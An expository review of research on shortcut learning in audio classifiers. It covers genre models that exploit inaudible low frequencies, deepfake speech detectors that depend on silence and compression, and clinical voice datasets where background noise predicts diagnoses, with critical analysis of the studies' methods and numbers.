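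Whether this makes the network a horse depends on its purpose. Competition rules fix the tempo of each ballroom dance, so someone choosing music for a dance class might be happy with a system that measures tempo. But the creators of the collection meant it to test recognition of rhythmic patterns, which stay the same when a band plays a little faster. *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, 2019) draws the same distinction between dance styles and rhythms. According to Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, a horse may be entirely sufficient for a particular application.

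That defence doesn't work for sound that people can't hear. *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) examined genre classifiers with some of the best published results on GTZAN, the collection that Kelly and Chockler later used. The classifiers received measurements of how the energy in many frequency bands rises and falls. By working through the calculations, the researchers found that 12 of the 85 simplest measurements came from bands centred below 20 hertz, under the range of human hearing.

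They then made three changes, all chosen in advance. First, they removed 70 copied or distorted recordings and kept each artist's music entirely in either the training or the test set, which lowered the scores. Next, they replaced the classifier with a decision tree, whose chain of yes-or-no questions shows which measurements it uses. Finally, they weakened the sound below 20 hertz in the test recordings, and the scores fell again. The classifiers had been using inaudible sound to recognise genres. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) suggests that this sound came from how the recordings were collected.

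GTZAN contains at least two shortcuts, inaudible sound and repeated artists, and a classifier may use both. To measure how they combine, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues propose testing the same trained classifier on four versions of the test set. Let its score be $y$ on the ordinary version, $y_1$ and $y_2$ when one shortcut is unavailable, and $y_{12}$ when both are. The quantity to look at is

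$$(y - y_{12}) - \bigl[(y - y_1) + (y - y_2)\bigr]$$

Suppose the score is 80% with both shortcuts, 70% without the inaudible sound, 65% without the repeated artists and 60% without either. The losses from removing each shortcut separately add up to 25 points, but removing both loses 20, so the result is −5. The two shortcuts partly duplicate each other, and removing only one would understate how much the classifier depends on it. A positive result would mean they reinforce each other.

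In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings by chosen amounts and concluded that a genre classifier may depend on the exact pitch to which the musicians had tuned, which should be irrelevant to genre.

Most current genre classifiers start from large pretrained networks, but they are not obviously better in this respect. The models that Kelly and Chockler tested in 2026 kept their labels even when dozens of pieces were mixed together and the result no longer sounded like any genre. Sturm and Flexer argue that neither more data nor a different kind of machine learning removes the underlying problem. Nobody appears to have checked whether the newer models use sound below 20 hertz. This would be easy with FreqReX, because a 30-second clip has only about 600 frequencies in that range, or 0.25% of the total. If they made up 5% of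 a sufficient subset, there would be reason to suspect that the model relies on them.

### Whether different models need the same frequencies

If several models have learned what blues sounds like, they should respond to much the same parts of a blues recording. Kelly and Chockler tested this in their April 2026 paper with five models for music genre, five for emotion in speech and three for detecting artificial voices. For each recording and model, they used FreqReX to find a sufficient subset, which is a smallest signal that keeps the label rather than a smallest change that alters it. They then turned the subset into sound and gave it to the other models for the same task.

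They call a signal transferable if every other model gives it the original label with low enough uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of each model's scores, which must be below a chosen fraction of $\log_2 n$, the maximum for $n$ labels. The percentages below don't include this uncertainty condition. They give the share of cases in which another model chose the original label, averaged over all pairs of models.

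| Task | Sufficient subsets | Necessary subsets | Guessing among equally common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | 26% | 42% | 10% |
| Emotion | 18% | 27% | about 14% |
| Real or fake speech, ASVspoof 2019 | 55% | 76% | 50% |
| Real or fake speech, In-the-Wild | 48% | 51% | 50% |

Kelly and Chockler conclude that the genre models can't all be using musical cues accurately, because they would then agree far more than 26% of the time. They also suggest that the higher figures for speech might reflect genuine information, at least in some detectors. The last column makes this doubtful, because the detectors had only two labels to choose from and agreed on sufficient subsets about as often as coin tosses would. The genre models agreed well above chance.

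Low transfer can occur even when two classifiers use the same features, so it is weaker evidence of different features than it seems. For example, two siren detectors might both count the same ten overtones, but one needs at least five to label a sound "siren" and the other needs at least six. The smallest signals for the first detector contain exactly five overtones, so the second rejects them all. The smallest signals for the second contain six, so the first accepts them all. Transfer is therefore 0% from the first detector to the second and 100% from the second to the first.

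Something like this may have happened with two of the emotion models. 79% of the second model's signals also worked on the first, but only 2% of the first model's signals worked on the second. A smallest signal is by design only just enough for the model it came from, so it will fail on a model that needs even slightly more evidence. The necessary subsets have to meet a further condition, and for genre they transferred much better. It would help to add a fixed number of extra frequencies to each sufficient subset and measure how quickly agreement rises. A steep rise would mean that the models differ mainly in how much evidence they need.

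Another reason for caution is that the study tested only one sufficient subset per recording and model, although most recordings probably have several. Two models that agree on every complete song might also react differently to the small part of it that is kept, while a shared default label would raise the figure.

Kelly and Chockler call a model a "flat-earther" if other models don't accept its signals and it doesn't accept theirs. Their main example is the emotion model that accepted 79% of another model's signals. Other models accepted only 11% of its own signals, which fits the first half of the definition. The second half fits less well, because it accepted about 19% of the signals from the remaining three models, which is no lower than usual. The other model in the 79% pair had the lowest acceptance rate of the five, at 8%.

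The clearest outlier is the first of three speech detectors, which worked differently from the other two in a way that ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed. All three started from versions of Wav2Vec2, and their accuracies on ASVspoof 2019 were 93%, 99% and 99%. When the researchers averaged many sufficient signals into one sound, the first detector kept the label for over 99% of the "real" signals but only 47% of the "fake" ones. The other two did the reverse, keeping it for 60% and 47% of the "real" signals and at least 97% of the "fake" ones. The energy of "real" signals was also concentrated in fewer frequencies than that of "fake" signals in the first detector, but spread across more frequencies in the other two.

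Kelly and Chockler also added the averaged "fake" signal to recordings of real speech. Two of the detectors then labeled the recordings "fake" about half the time, while the outlier almost never did. The opposite change, intended to make fake speech pass as real, didn't work on any of the three. These results make sense if a detector labels a sound "real" unless it detects signs of fakery, since adding sound can introduce those signs but can't remove them. That would also explain why all three label near-silence "real". The paper's main text doesn't report results for an equally strong signal of another kind, so the two detectors may have reacted simply because the added sound was unfamiliar.

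### What deepfake detectors depend on

The best-documented shortcut in deepfake detection is the longer silence around real speech in ASVspoof 2019. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Müller and colleagues showed in 2021 that removing this silence makes a trained detector's error several times larger. The 2021 ASVspoof challenge included hidden test recordings without the non-speech parts, and the leading systems did worse on them.

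The new study, from November 2026, tests how much individual layers of a network depend on the silence at the start and end of recordings. It trained small classifiers on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM Base, a pretrained speech network, without altering the network. One set of classifiers learned from the original recordings and another from copies with the silence removed. Each classifier then labeled both versions of the test recordings.

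For classifiers trained on the original recordings, removing silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. All of these classifiers had therefore learned to rely on silence. The effect varied with the method used to make the fake voices, with the error rate rising by 16.7 to 24.3 points for one method and falling slightly for another.

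This matters for the common practice of ranking a network's layers to find where it represents the signs of fake speech. The study compared the rankings with and without silence using Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs of layers in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, and $\tau$ was 0.58, so about 52 pairs kept their order and 14 switched. Layer 5 remained the best, but layers 1 and 2 fell to near the bottom. Their earlier positions had partly reflected how well they represented silence.

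Trimming is a deliberately chosen change, and it can remove more than intended. The study's main setting removed only sound at least 40 dB quieter than the loudest part of a recording. Settings that removed more sound changed the ranking further and moved the best layer from 5 to 6, but they may also have cut off quiet speech.

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) studied three detectors built on WavLM (AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS) using a newer collection, ASVspoof 5. They scored each moment of a recording with an attribution method. Three specialists then spent about 40 hours in total listening to the highest-scoring moments in 100 recordings and describing what they heard. They concluded that AASIST mostly responds to background and silence, CA-MHFA to details in individual speech sounds, and SLS to the edges of words and the overall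 spectrum.

The researchers checked these descriptions by altering the suspected cues across the whole test set. They changed pauses and loud speech inside the network rather than in the sound, so those two edits can't be played as audio. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Change | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Pauses made to resemble real silence | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
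| Loudest speech sounds smoothed over | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |
| Range from 1,000 to 1,600 hertz weakened | 4.53% | 5.55% | 4.53% |
| Loud and quiet parts made more equal | 6.78% | 7.67% | 7.32% |

After the change to the pauses, AASIST accepted nearly every fake recording with its original threshold for classifying a recording as fake. Staněk and colleagues regard this as direct confirmation that AASIST relies on silence. But its equal error rate, which allows a new threshold, rose by only one percentage point.

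A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose real recordings score between 1 and 3, fake ones score between 5 and 7, and the detector labels anything above 4 as fake. If an edit lowers every score by 4, the detector labels all the fakes as real, but a new threshold of 0 separates the two groups perfectly. The pauses evidently strongly affect the level of AASIST's scores, but they matter much less for telling real speech from fake. The edit also mixed in the average of real silence, so it isn't surprising that the scores moved towards "real".

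The results for loud speech sounds fit the specialists' descriptions poorly. Smoothing over these sounds hardly changed the error of CA-MHFA, the detector that supposedly focuses on them. It harmed AASIST far more, though AASIST supposedly relies more on the background. The researchers suggest that AASIST treats the smoothing as a sign of fakery. If so, the main effect should have been to make it reject more real speech. Those rejections did rise, from about 4% to 9%, but the share of fake recordings it accepted rose more, from about 4% to 22%. The masking has shown that the three detectors differ, but not which features each one uses.

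The last row of the table is the most convincing. The researchers turned down the loudest moments and then made the whole recording louder, which produces an ordinary playable sound. With their thresholds unchanged, all three detectors then rejected about twice as many real recordings. The specialists had independently noticed the same weakness, because most of the detectors' confident mistakes involved heavily compressed audio files. The detectors apparently treat the effects of ordinary compression as signs of an artificial voice, so they could label a real person on a poor phone line as fake.

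### Clinical recordings and the sound of the room

Researchers hope to detect illnesses such as depression and Parkinson's disease from a person's voice. But if patients and healthy volunteers are recorded in different rooms or with different microphones, a classifier may learn to recognise those differences instead of the illness. Liu, Feng and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2024, in which the silent parts of recordings in a collection used to detect Alzheimer's disease were enough to classify them with nearly 100% accuracy.

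In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five widely used collections. They trained separate classifiers on whole recordings, on the first second alone, and on the parts where a speech detector found no speech. They then repeated this after running noise-removal software. The table gives their results using measurements from a pretrained speech network. The scores are F-scores weighted by class size, where 1 is perfect.

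| Collection and task | Whole recording | No speech | Whole, noise removed | No speech, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

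Classifiers could recognise dysarthria in TORGO as well without speech as with it, even though dysarthria is a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. Loudness was among the most useful measurements, and it depends heavily on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But when Jouaiti and Ma brought all the TORGO recordings to the same loudness, classifiers given only the silent parts still scored 0.92, so there must be other cues. Removing noise lowered the corresponding score in the table from 0.90 to 0.71, which suggests that background sound is one of them.

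UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the task there was to recognise where the recording took place. The score of 0.89 without speech shows how easily these measurements reveal the recording site. If a collection recorded its patients in one place and its healthy volunteers in another, a classifier could likewise tell the two groups apart by recording site.

The depression result looks like the same problem but may not be. Only 66 of the 275 people in that collection, or 24%, have the label "depressed". A classifier that called everyone "not depressed" would have an F-score of about 0.86 on that group and zero on the other, for a weighted score of

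$$0.76 \times 0.86 \approx 0.66$$

if the test set had the same proportions. With the two other sets of measurements that Jouaiti and Ma tried, whole recordings scored 0.66 and 0.75. Equal scores with and without speech may therefore mean that neither classifier had learned very much, rather than that both had found a shortcut.

Some of the test sets were also tiny. TORGO has 15 speakers, and the classifiers trained on about 80% of them, leaving about three for testing. One patient who sat unusually close to the microphone could change the result. The MDVR-KCL test set had seven or eight people, and with one set of measurements, its speech-free score rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise removal, which is hard to explain except by chance.

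These scores also don't show whether a classifier trained on whole recordings uses the silent parts. The classifiers in each column were trained on that column's kind of input, so a high score without speech shows that the silent parts contain enough information to predict the label, but a classifier that had speech available might have ignored them. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they haven't shown that all the performance comes from such cues, and they don't identify the precise source. In a more direct test, they trained classifiers on only the first second of each recording, which in TORGO contains no speech 85% of the time, and applied them to whole recordings. The scores were between 0.65 and 0.84, similar to those of classifiers trained on whole recordings.

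### Signs that models use the intended features

The shortcuts found so far come from how people assembled the datasets. Real and fake voices had different amounts of silence, each ballroom dance had its usual tempo, and a clinic had its own background noise. Such cues should be less useful on recordings from elsewhere, and this is true of silence. Xiao and colleagues, cited in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured how much of the difference between real and fake speech inside two pretrained networks is related to silence. The share was 13–14% on ASVspoof 2019 but at most 0.5% on In-the-Wild, which contains recordings of public figures from many sources.

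Classifiers can learn more general signs of fake speech when they can't use silence as a shortcut. At layers 6, 8 and 9 of WavLM, classifiers trained on recordings without the surrounding silence made fewer errors on In-the-Wild than those trained on the originals, even when the In-the-Wild recordings kept their own silence. In-the-Wild wasn't part of their training data, so they must have learned signs of fake speech that exist outside ASVspoof 2019.

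CA-MHFA is the best example of a detector that doesn't need silence. When Staněk and colleagues altered the pauses, its equal error rate rose by only 0.06 percentage points, and its decisions at the original threshold hardly changed. This rules out silence as a shortcut, but the puzzling result for loud speech sounds leaves open what the detector does use. The specialists also found that natural breathing was one of the few things all three detectors tended to treat as a sign of real speech. Breathing is a sensible cue because voice generators often reproduce it badly. This finding rests on an attribution method and careful listening, and nobody removed the breaths to see whether the labels changed.

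Kelly and Chockler found that the frequencies sufficient for their three detectors to reach a decision still contained the speech. Software transcribed these frequencies alone almost exactly as it transcribed the original recordings, with a similarity of about 0.99 out of 1. For two of the detectors, removing the necessary frequencies left almost no intelligible speech. Those two may be relying on the voice itself, as they should, or they may just need most of the recording, whatever it contains. The result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the detectors label near-silence as real, unless they do so with too little confidence to meet the study's requirements.

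The best clinical evidence comes from Parkinson's disease. In both the MDVR-KCL and NeuroVoz collections, classifiers did worse without speech than with it, and in MDVR-KCL the score without speech was no better than guessing. The gap in NeuroVoz was largest with a standard set of 88 voice measurements. After noise removal, whole recordings scored 0.71 and the parts without speech scored 0.48. NeuroVoz speakers were reportedly all recorded in the same environment with the same equipment, which probably explains the low scores without speech. The parts without speech still scored as high as 0.71 before noise removal, so some background cue may remain. A researcher could test whether a trained classifier uses that cue by swapping the pauses between patients' and healthy speakers' recordings while leaving the speech alone. If the labels didn't change, the classifier would be using the voice.
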